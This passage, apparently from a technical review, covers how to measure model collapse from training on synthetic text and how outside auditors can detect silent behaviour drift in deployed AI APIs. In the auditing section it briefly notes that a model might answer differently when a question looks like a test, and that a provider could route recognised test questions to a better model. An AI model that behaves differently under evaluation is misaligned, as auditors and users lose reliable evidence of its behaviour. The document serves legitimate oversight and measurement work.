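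None of the test data came from recursive training. The score is therefore relevant to whether developers train on growing amounts of model output, but it can't show whether that output does harm.

Myakala and colleagues tested for harm by hiding eight invented facts in a corpus that was 70% synthetic and fine-tuning a small model on it. The model recalled all eight facts when the synthetic text came from templates and seven when it came from a language model, so there was no accuracy deficit for the filter to repair. The test was probably too easy, because the corpus was so small that the model saw each fact many times. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring 75% of batches, they also deleted some of the facts, and recall fell to six and five, respectively.

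On a real corpus, the human-written documents that a filter is most likely to delete are the unusual ones, so an overly strict filter could cause the loss of rare content it was meant to prevent.

Computing time is another obstacle. One processor core would take five to ten months to run the three models on a billion tokens, although graphics chips and processing documents in batches would make this much faster. *No Model Required* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation because it estimates a text's entropy from the text alone. The paper found that, over several generations of fine-tuning, this estimate moved in the same direction as a model-based one in 30 of 39 topics, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The estimate is therefore good enough for a rough warning, but not for deciding which documents to delete.

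### Perplexity on frozen human text

After training, a developer can test every generation on the same human-written passages, provided these never enter a training set. Keeping the passages fixed makes the results easier to interpret. The average surprise per passage, which determines perplexity, has two parts:

$$E_{\text{human}}[-\log p_{\text{model}}] = H(\text{human}) + \text{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

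H is the unpredictability of the human text. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the extra surprise caused by errors in the model's probabilities. If every model is tested on the same passages, H stays constant, so a rise in perplexity must come from the model.

Perplexity on held-out human text can test whether recursive training removes content, but it averages over all tokens, so it can miss the loss of rare words. If a word makes up one in 100,000 tokens and the probability the model gives it falls to a hundredth of what it was, that change alone raises perplexity only from 20 to 20.001.

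Perplexity on human text can also improve before it gets worse. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, trained GPT-2 recursively on Wikipedia text and also measured the entropy of its predictions on a fixed set of examples:

| Generation | Entropy, standard loop | Perplexity, standard loop | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
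| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

A developer who compared generation 3 with generation 0 would have seen an improvement, even though perplexity was already rising from its lowest point.

Zhang proposes using entropy as an earlier warning of collapse, triggered when it falls below half its starting value. In five runs on children's stories, this happened a median of two generations before collapse. But Zhang counts a model as collapsed only once its perplexity reaches five times its lowest value. By that rule, GPT-2 collapsed in generation 7, and the entropy warning came in generation 4. A developer watching for perplexity to rise would have noticed in generation 3.

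The alarm would also have gone off in generation 2 of the run with 10% real data, even though that run never collapsed and ended with a lower perplexity than it started with. Ordinary fine-tuning changes entropy too. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, after training on the same tasks, entropy on a fixed reference set rose in a Gemma model but mostly fell in Qwen and Llama models.

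An early warning is still useful because models can be harder to repair after more generations. Zhang tried to repair models from different generations of one run on children's stories. After a small amount of training that included 0.5% real data, the generation 4 model recovered to a perplexity of 57, but the generation 8 model only reached 124. A longer repair with 10% real data brought both below 40.

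### Perplexity on the model's own text

When a model scores text sampled from its own unaltered probabilities, the KL term is zero. Perplexity then depends only on the model's entropy, so it measures how narrow the model's output is, not how well it matches human writing. This is why He and colleagues' X-ray model could have a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones.

The gap between the two perplexities is more informative than the model's score on its own text. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues found a gap in their fine-tuned Llama model, but not in the original model on the same two sets of text. A gap can appear after a single round of fine-tuning, so a developer should compare it with the gap at generation 0. The sampling settings also have to stay the same, because a lower temperature makes the generated text more predictable and widens the gap even if the model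 hasn't changed.

Some researchers use a separate, fixed model to score generated text. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, show that these scores can be badly misleading. When they replaced a growing share of a text sample with copies of a single passage, its perplexity improved (became lower). The variety of tokens within each passage, which is usually reported alongside perplexity, didn't change. Neither measure detects this repetition because neither compares one passage with another. The choice of scoring model also matters. GPT-2 Large gave its own text a perplexity of 7.5 and text from the more capable GPT-2 XL a perplexity of 8.5.

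### Recall of facts, grouped by rarity

Developers can see the loss of rare facts more easily if they test those facts separately. One way is to count how often each fact appears in the original human data, group the facts by count (one mention, two to ten, eleven to a hundred, and so on), and ask every generation of models the same questions. The theory predicts that losses will start in the group with the fewest mentions.

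This is the most direct test of the premise that rare content disappears. It also tests whether the loss produces false answers, as long as the developer records wrong answers separately from "I don't know".

The test of true and false continuations used by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues could be adapted for this. They wrote five questions for every paragraph of the training text but did not group the facts by rarity. Their test is also easy to pass. A model that gives the true continuation a probability of 0.02% and the false one 0.01% passes, although it would hardly ever write either.

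Lucky guesses can also make a model seem to forget facts it never knew. If a model knows 40% of the rare facts and guesses the rest, it scores 70% on a two-option test, and three in seven of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If a developer then tracks only the facts that generation 0 got right, later generations will score lower on them even if they have lost no knowledge, because lucky guesses don't always repeat. Comparing these models with a control trained on human data for the same number of rounds shows how much of the loss is real.

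The categories used to measure degradation have to be narrow. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) warns that the number of examples in a rare category can hold steady or grow while its typical members disappear, because distorted examples of common things get counted in it. For example, a hospital's count of "unusual fractures" could stay the same because garbled reports of common wrist fractures had replaced reports of hyoid fractures.

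### Distance from the reference distribution

A developer can also compare large samples of generated and human texts, without writing any questions. Software turns each text into an embedding, and two measures borrowed from image generation describe how the samples overlap. *Precision* is the share of generated texts that lie close to a human text, and *recall* is the share of human texts that lie close to a generated text. A text counts as close to one in the other sample if it falls within that text's neighbourhood, which usually extends to that text's k-th nearest neighbour in its own sample.

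A model that writes a typical normal report for every X-ray has 100% precision and low recall. If it starts producing nonsense, its precision falls. Low recall is therefore evidence that outputs have become uniform. High precision doesn't show that they are true, because "a nodule in the left lung" and "no nodule in the left lung" differ by one word and may have similar embeddings.

*MAUVE*, a popular score for generated text, summarises both kinds of mismatch in one number between 0 and 1, where 1 means a perfect match. The software sorts the embeddings of both samples into clusters and calculates the share of human texts (p) and generated texts (q) in each. It then measures how far p and q each are from a mixture of the two,

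$$r_\lambda = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)q$$

for many values of λ, and combines the results. The mixture keeps the numbers finite when a cluster contains only human texts, but it also softens the penalty for a missing topic. If 1% of human texts are about nodules and no generated ones are, this adds only 0.007 to the human side's divergence at λ = ½.

Kornhardt and colleagues found other weaknesses in MAUVE. The score still depended on the number of samples at 5,000 texts, and the standard version, which uses only the model's internal state at the last token, missed random words inserted at the beginning of a text. Their alternative, SOL, uses the state at every token and detected both the inserted words and the repeated passages.

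Whichever formula is used, these distances can't replace a targeted test of rare facts, because the sample may not contain them. A topic that appears in one human text per 10,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 5,000. The distances may still show degradation sooner than word counts do. In its recursive runs, *SIGMA* (2026) found that embeddings became more concentrated early, while a measure of repeated phrases rose gradually and sometimes jumped later.

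### Tracking confidence across generations

The measures so far don't show whether wrong answers keep their confidence. For that, a developer needs questions with known answers and the model's probabilities. Sumit and colleagues used a procedure that others can copy:

1. Fit a temperature on one half of the questions so that generation 0 is well calibrated.
2. Freeze that temperature and apply it to every later generation.
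3. On the other half, subtract accuracy from average confidence. The change in this difference over the generations is the calibration drift.
4. Swap the halves and average the two results.
5. Calculate AUROC and the error rate among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence.

Without the first step, almost any change that softens an extremely overconfident model would look like an improvement.

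The error rate in the top fifth shows whether the model's surest answers have become less reliable, whatever its average confidence. It showed a decline in Sumit and colleagues' experiment that barely changed AUROC. But with only 120 answers in the top fifth, an error rate of 13% typically varies by about three percentage points by chance. A test with 10,000 questions would reduce that variation to less than one point.

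The developer should store log-probabilities at full precision. At generation 0, the Qwen model gave 283 of its 600 answers a confidence of at least 99.9999%, and rounding would have turned many of these into ties. A later model with less extreme confidence would have had fewer ties, so it might have appeared to rank its answers better even if it did not.

### Correcting confidence without labelled answers

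Refitting the temperature normally requires new questions with known answers. *Entropy matching* needs only the questions. The developer chooses the temperature at which the new model's average entropy equals that of the calibrated first model:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i(\text{new model},\,T_g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i(\text{first model},\,T_0)$$

Suppose the first model, once calibrated, gave its top answer a probability of 80% on every two-option question, and the new model gives 94%. These are odds of 4 to 1 and about 16 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so it lowers the new model's probability to about 80%.

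Sumit and colleagues found that, for all but one of the training methods they tried, entropy matching gave an expected calibration error within 0.010 of that achieved with labelled answers. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers, it also lowered the error from 0.247 to 0.057, while labels lowered it to 0.059.

Entropy matching assumes that the model is still right about as often as before. If accuracy in the example had fallen from 80% to 60%, the method would still restore 80% confidence and leave the model overconfident by 20 points. An occasional labelled test is therefore still necessary to check accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed in any of these experiments, so nobody has tested the method in the situation the safety argument describes.

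### Whether uncertainty fails before accuracy

If a model's confidence became unreliable before its accuracy fell, tracking that reliability would give developers an early warning. *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It studies *conformal prediction*, a method that lists several possible answers and aims to include the right one a set share of the time, such as 90%. The share it achieves is called *coverage*.

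The developer first takes, say, 200 questions with known answers and calculates a score for each:

$$s = -\log p(\text{right answer})$$

The 181st smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new question, the list includes every option whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the old ones and the model hasn't changed. Gao and Liu (2025) also point out in *Model Uncertainty Quantification by Conformal Prediction in Continual Learning* that learning tasks in sequence breaks the method's assumptions.

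Coverage can fall without any change in accuracy. Suppose the threshold for including an answer in the list is a probability of at least 10%. On a question the model gets wrong, it might at first give the wrong answer 70% and the right one 25%, so the list contains the right answer. After more training, the model makes the same mistake with more confidence, giving the two answers 93% and 5%, and the right answer drops off the list.

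Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on sequences of different tasks and kept the old thresholds. Across seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. In one extreme case, Llama-3 8B lost 31 points of coverage but only 3 points of accuracy.

These comparisons may exaggerate the difference, because some of the models started with low accuracy. In the one run published in detail, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's coverage on a language-inference task fell from 87% to 34% after it trained on movie-review sentiment. But its accuracy on that task started at 30%, and guessing among the three options would give about 33%. Accuracy on two other tasks in the run also started at or below the level of guessing. Coverage on the inference task rose to 70% after the next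 round of training, so a single low reading doesn't establish a trend.

Refitting the threshold on 200 reserved questions per task after each update reduced the average coverage loss to 1.5 points. The developer should also report how long the lists are, because a list of every option is useless even though it has 100% coverage. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* notes that requiring high coverage can produce excessively large lists for questions with no answer.

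None of the models in *Continual Calibration* were trained on generated text, but *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied synthetic data and also reports that calibration worsened before accuracy fell. After one round with 30% synthetic data, a 6.9-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error on mathematics problems rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while its accuracy fell only from 24.1% to 23.8%. However, three other tables in the paper give the accuracy as 19.3% for the same model, task and round. If that figure is right, accuracy fell in the same round that calibration worsened, so the calibration error gave no early warning.

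Accuracy never fell appreciably in the loop run by Sumit and colleagues, so that experiment also can't show whether confidence or accuracy changes first. Developers should therefore track both and not rely on one to predict the other.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it detects | Access needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSentry score | Text that differs from older human writing | Training data, a clean reference sample, three small models | Can flag unusual human text; untested on recursively generated text |
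| Perplexity on frozen human text | Overall loss of fit | Token probabilities | Hides rare losses; can improve before it gets worse |
| Gap between perplexity on human text and on the model's own | Narrowing of the output | Token probabilities, generated samples | Changes with sampling settings and ordinary fine-tuning |
| Entropy on fixed examples | Concentration of probability | Token probabilities | False alarm in a run that didn't collapse |
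| Recall of facts by rarity | Loss of rare facts, and false answers if scored separately | Original data for counting mentions, the model | Lucky guesses; categories that are too broad |
| Precision and recall, MAUVE | Missing or unrealistic kinds of text | Human and generated samples, an embedding model | Can't tell true from false; miss topics absent from the sample |
| Calibration drift | Change in overall confidence relative to accuracy | Probabilities, labelled questions | Misses errors that move up the confidence ranking |
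| AUROC | Loss of discrimination | Probabilities, labelled questions | Can hide a decline among the surest answers |
| Error rate in the most confident fifth | Less reliable top answers | Probabilities, labelled questions | Noisy in small tests |
| Conformal coverage | Right answers that the model now rules out | Probabilities, labelled questions for each task | Rises if the lists simply get longer |

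## Detecting drift in a deployed system from outside

A hospital that pays for access to a chatbot usually has neither its weights nor its training data. Like most auditors and regulators, it can only ask questions and keep the answers. Those answers are enough to detect *drift*, a change in a system's behaviour between two dates, whatever its cause. They are also enough to measure the change that matters most to the safety argument, a rise in the joint confident-error rate (the share of all questions that get a confident wrong answer). The basic method is to ask an old and a new release the same questions under the same conditions.

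### Choosing the questions

The auditor writes questions whose answers people can verify, and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Many of the questions should concern rare facts, because recursive training removes those first. An outsider can't count how often a fact appears in the training data, but its frequency in an old public collection, such as a pre-2022 copy of Wikipedia, is a reasonable substitute.

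Suppose a new release makes more confident errors on rare facts but not on common ones (the figures are invented):

| Share of questions with a confident wrong answer | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 2% | 2% |
| Rare facts | 8% | 12% |
| Panel in which half the questions are rare | 5% | 7% |
| Ordinary use, in which 5% are rare | 2.3% | 2.5% |

Detecting this change takes about 2,200 questions per release with the panel and about 92,000 with a random sample of users' questions. However, the panel's 7% error rate greatly overstates how often users encounter confident errors. The auditor should also report separate error rates for common and rare facts, and weight them by each group's share of real use to estimate the effect on users.

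### Keeping everything else the same

Developers send questions to a model and receive answers through an interface called an *API*. Each request names either a dated version of the model, which is supposed to stay fixed, or an alias, which the provider can point at newer models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. An auditor should request a dated version and store the version name returned with each answer. People who use a chatbot app can't do this. None of the seven providers in the study that ran both an app and an API disclosed which dated version the app was using.

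The auditor also fixes the standing instructions, temperature, length limit and any tools, such as web search. Some models don't allow all of this. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how models from five providers chose between start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Claude Fable 5.1 didn't accept a temperature setting, and users couldn't switch off Gemini 3.7 Flash's reasoning. In such cases the auditor can only record that the provider's defaults applied, and those defaults may change.

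Whether a test detects drift can depend on whether the model's reasoning is switched on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how often the model turned down resources or powers it didn't need. With reasoning off, it did so about 30 percentage points less often after training on 75% harmful advice than after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning on, the difference was about one point, which could easily be chance. Kaplan measured the model's inclinations, not its knowledge, and nobody has shown that reasoning hides a loss of facts in the same way. Even so, an auditor should test the setting that people use, and test both if the operator might switch reasoning off to save money.

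### Asking for answers and confidence

Each question goes into a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The order should be random because a system may change during the test. In one of Facchini's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for founders from elite universities was more than 50% larger in the second half than in the first, although this could have been chance.

The auditor asks the model for a short answer and the chance, from 0 to 100, that the answer is right, and allows it to reply "I don't know". The auditor uses the same wording in every round, because different wording could itself change the stated numbers. The auditor also sets the threshold for a confident answer, such as 90, in advance. Stated confidence is often a poor guide to a model's accuracy, but any chatbot can provide it.

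Asking each question several times also shows how often the answers agree, which the auditor should report separately.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that an update may reduce hallucinations while increasing refusals, so the auditor counts abstentions separately but keeps them in the total.

### Grading the answers

Asking each of two releases 2,200 questions, five times each, produces 22,000 answers. People can't realistically grade them all, so another model has to compare each answer with the answer key. This judge should be an open model that the auditor can download and keep, because a provider could change a hosted one without notice.

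Kaplan used an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as the judge. When it labelled 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In a separate sample of 60, its labels matched those of two reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. However, one of those reviewers was an AI assistant, and Kaplan labelled only 20 replies, so human checking was limited.

A judge can make errors and still be useful if its errors stay the same. Suppose it catches 90% of confident errors and wrongly flags 1% of all other answers. If the true rate is p, the judge reports

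$$0.9\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)$$

True rates of 5% and 7% produce measured rates of 5.5% and 7.2%. The false flags nearly cancel when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other, so the measured rise is 1.8 points instead of 2. But if the judge began wrongly flagging 3% of the other answers, the measured rate for a model with a constant true rate of 5% would rise from 5.5% to 7.4%.

If the judge changes between releases, grades can shift even when the answers have not. To prevent this, the auditor stores the old release's answers and has one judge grade both sets together, in mixed order. That judge could still favour one release, for instance if that release's answers are longer, so people should grade a random sample from each release without knowing which release produced each answer.

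### How many questions it takes

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a rise in the joint confident-error rate from 5% to 7%. If each release gets its own random set of questions, the number needed per release is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.07,

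$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475+0.0651)}{0.0004} \approx 2{,}200$$

The two constants add up to 2.8, so a test can reliably detect a difference of 2.8 standard errors, which Kaplan calls the minimum detectable drift. Detecting smaller changes would take many more questions, about 8,200 per release for a rise from 5% to 6%.

Asking both releases the same questions takes fewer, because some questions are hard for both and others are easy for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing such differences question by question. The results might look like this:

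| | New release: confident error | New release: anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Old release: confident error | 3% | 2% |
| Old release: anything else | 4% | 91% |

The old release's rate is 5% and the new one's is 7%, as before. The 94% of questions with the same result for both releases don't contribute to the difference. Let b be the share on which only the old release makes a confident error (2%) and c the share on which only the new one does (4%). The number of questions is then

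$$n = \frac{7.85\,\bigl[b+c-(c-b)^2\bigr]}{(c-b)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0596}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}170$$

The saving depends on how much the two releases' errors overlap. If the errors were unrelated, b and c would be 4.65% and 6.65%, and the formula would give 2,200 again.

For paired pass-or-fail results like these, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of disagreement. With 1,170 questions, the auditor would expect about 23 new successes and 47 new confident errors:

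$$z = \frac{47-23}{\sqrt{47+23}} \approx 2.9$$

Since this exceeds 1.96, the rise is statistically significant.

Repeated answers to one question don't count as separate questions. Suppose the auditor asks 440 questions five times each, and two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6. The 2,200 answers then carry as much information as

$$\frac{2{,}200}{1+(5-1)\times 0.6} \approx 650$$

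separate questions. For the same reason, Kaplan treats six paraphrases of a question as one unit. An auditor with repeated answers should average them for each question and then compare the averages.

If the test finds no significant change, the auditor still has to say how large a change the test could have missed. Suppose the new release's rate is 0.3 points higher on 1,170 shared questions, and the two releases get different results on about 6% of them. The 90% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to +1.5 points, so the true rate could have risen by as much as 1.5 points.

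Testing many subjects separately raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent subjects, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% even if nothing has changed. In a public comparison of models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The auditor should therefore choose the main measure before seeing any answers.

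### Testing whether two versions answer alike

Running the whole panel every day would be expensive and would expose its questions. An auditor can use cheaper tests to decide when to run it. These tests check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, without grading the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this approach for language models behind an API. The user sends the same prompts to two versions and collects several answers from each. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then compares the average similarity within and between the versions:

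$$D = S_{\text{old}} + S_{\text{new}} - 2\,S_{\text{between}}$$

If the versions answer alike, D should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the old version match at 12 positions on average, two from the new version match at 14, and an old answer and a new one match at 10. Then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To check whether 6 is unusual, the user shuffles the answers between the two versions 1,000 times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 50 shuffles give 6 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

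In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each version, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes were adding hidden watermarks and storing the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The test was much weaker when the loss of precision was slight. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial *endpoints* (one provider's service for one model) with the Llama weights Meta published. The test flagged 11 as different, when one or two would be expected by chance.

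These results don't show that 11 providers had swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that running the same model on different software could trigger the test. It also found that the test detected reduced precision in smaller models less than 20% of the time.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another test, which compares an API with a reference model that the auditor runs. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the API and, according to *DiFR* (2025), typically 100 from the reference model. It then checks whether the API's answers rank as expected if the models were the same. The test requires the reference model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to monitor a closed model.

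Token probabilities allow much cheaper tests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages ten requests from each date and compares the averages. The researchers tried it on 290 altered copies of five open models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. AUROC here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one:

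| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Many of these alterations were much smaller than those in the 2024 simulations, which helps explain why Model Equality Testing did poorly. The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed any of them. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities.

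*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. The auditor looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, the model normally writes its most likely token, so even a tiny change to the model can make it write the same one of the two every time. The auditor first samples each of five such prompts 50 times, and later checks take only three samples per prompt.

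The method uses several prompts to reduce false alarms. Three samples from an unchanged 50:50 tie are identical 25% of the time, but this happens on all five prompts at once only about once in 1,000 checks. On a similar set of altered models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same cost. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected one of these endpoints to a different model.

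Such tests are good at detecting change but poor at measuring harm. New software can set them off even if every answer is as accurate as before. They could also miss a new filter that affects only medical questions, because a prompt like "x" would never trigger it. An auditor should therefore run the panel at regular intervals even when the tests detect no change.

### What can distort the comparison

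The provider receives every question the auditor asks, so a private panel doesn't stay entirely private. If the developer trains the next release on those questions with correct answers, the release will do better on the panel than on other questions, which could hide a rise in errors. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders access to non-public ones, so that providers can't tune their models to a known test.

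However, an auditor can pair answers to fresh questions only if the old release is still available. It is therefore best to compare releases while both are available, so that the auditor can put new questions to both on the same day. This period may be short or may not exist. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later, and OpenAI then gave three months' notice that it would shut that model down.

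Panel questions should also look like ordinary ones. A provider that recognised them could send them to a better model than its customers get, and the model might answer differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan found that answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, but couldn't rule out an effect.

A dated version name helps but doesn't prove that the system is unchanged. None of the nine providers examined in *Silent Updates* gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the API was the one in its published safety evaluation. An auditor who runs a cheap distribution test between panel rounds is more likely to notice a silent change and work out when it happened.

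Results also vary between runs of the same release. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because different hardware and the other requests a server is handling can slightly alter a model's probabilities. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) therefore measured the ordinary variation by repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times, at temperatures of both 0 and 0.7.

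The sample-size formulas allow for chance in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, but not for changes in how the provider runs the model. To measure those changes, the auditor runs the panel twice on the old release, some weeks apart. Facchini did this with the dated GPT-4.1 version and found no detectable change over five weeks, which strengthened the evidence for a change over the preceding year. But Claude Fable 5.1's answers changed significantly over the same five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. If two runs of the old release differ as much as the old and new releases do, the auditor has no good evidence that the new release behaves differently.

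The auditor may also need the provider's permission. Six of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined had terms that prohibited benchmarking or restricted competitive use in ways that could cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith tests in the public interest.

### What a measured change can establish

From a successful comparison, the auditor learns that behaviour changed, in which direction and by how much. In the paired example, the new release's confident-error rate on the panel is 2 points higher, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 points. The auditor can also report whether the rise came from rare facts and whether the model declined more or fewer questions. A regulator could respond, for instance by requiring the provider to investigate or to keep the old release available.

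The answers can't show why behaviour changed. New weights, new standing instructions or a less precise copy of the old model could each raise the rate from 5% to 7%. Facchini couldn't tell from the outputs whether OpenAI had changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or had replaced the model behind the name. Asking more questions would measure the change more precisely but wouldn't reveal its cause.

Providers could make drift easier to detect by attaching to every answer a record of the version that produced it, as Facchini recommends. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each version by a *content hash*, a code calculated from the files, so an auditor can verify that two versions are identical. A different hash would show that the files had changed, but the auditor would still need the developer's training records to find out whether the change involved training on generated text.

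## Telling collapse apart from other causes of worse answers

An auditor without the developer's training records has to use other evidence to infer why a model's answers got worse. Collapse is one possible cause, but several well-known declines turned out to have others, and published figures on confident errors have mostly improved.

### Public figures on confident errors

A test of obscure facts run by the company Artificial Analysis comes close to measuring the joint confident-error rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The model can't search the web, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each reply as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The two best-known results are

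$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% of questions and had an index of 4.8, so it answered about 31% wrongly. These count as confident errors in the sense that the model chose to answer despite the warning.

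At launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A model that refused every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* added a result for that model soon afterwards. For 2026 there are the September results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* and those in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a set of questions revised in October. Some of these figures follow from the published ones by arithmetic:

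| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 40% | 43% | 85–90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised questions | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

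Anthropic's and Google's newer models both gave fewer wrong answers than their older ones, yet the hallucination rate of Anthropic's models rose from 48% to 73%. That rate covers only questions the model didn't get right. Fable 5.1 had far fewer of those (33% instead of 64%) but guessed on a larger share of them. Someone who tracked only the hallucination rate would conclude that the newer model misleads people more, even though it gave fewer false answers to the same questions.

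*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, introduced, measures confidence differently. Each model states a percentage with its answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* compares these percentages with accuracy using a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps extra weight:

$$\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2}$$

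At launch, the models had errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. By February 2026, the error was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Calibration error can fall this much without the models becoming more cautious. A model that always states 96% confidence has a calibration error of 88% if it is right on 8% of questions, and 50% if it is right on 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 45.9%, so its error could have fallen only because it knew more. Other models do differ in caution. In Scale AI's table from August 2025, two models with accuracies of 20% and 22% had calibration errors of 34% and 72%.

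The launch figures also make the early models look unusually bad, because question writers had to submit questions that several leading models got wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested that the answer key could be incorrect for around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. If so, a model that confidently gave the right answer to one of those questions would be counted as confidently wrong.

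Public measures can even conflict for the same models. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han (2025) found that these two models had clearly lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than their predecessors. But the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with them, reported that they gave more false answers to questions about people, with hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% compared with 47%).

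None of these series includes a version of the same model trained without generated text, so they can't rule out that such text does some harm. Rising benchmark scores can't rule it out either, for the same reason. The series do show that confident errors can rise or fall sharply for reasons unrelated to collapse.

### A changed habit that looked like a lost ability

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published a widely reported study of how ChatGPT had changed. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers took this drop as proof that the model had become much less capable.

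Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, even though neither can tell primes from other numbers. After testing numbers that were not prime, they concluded that GPT-4's usual answer had changed but its ability to identify primes had not.

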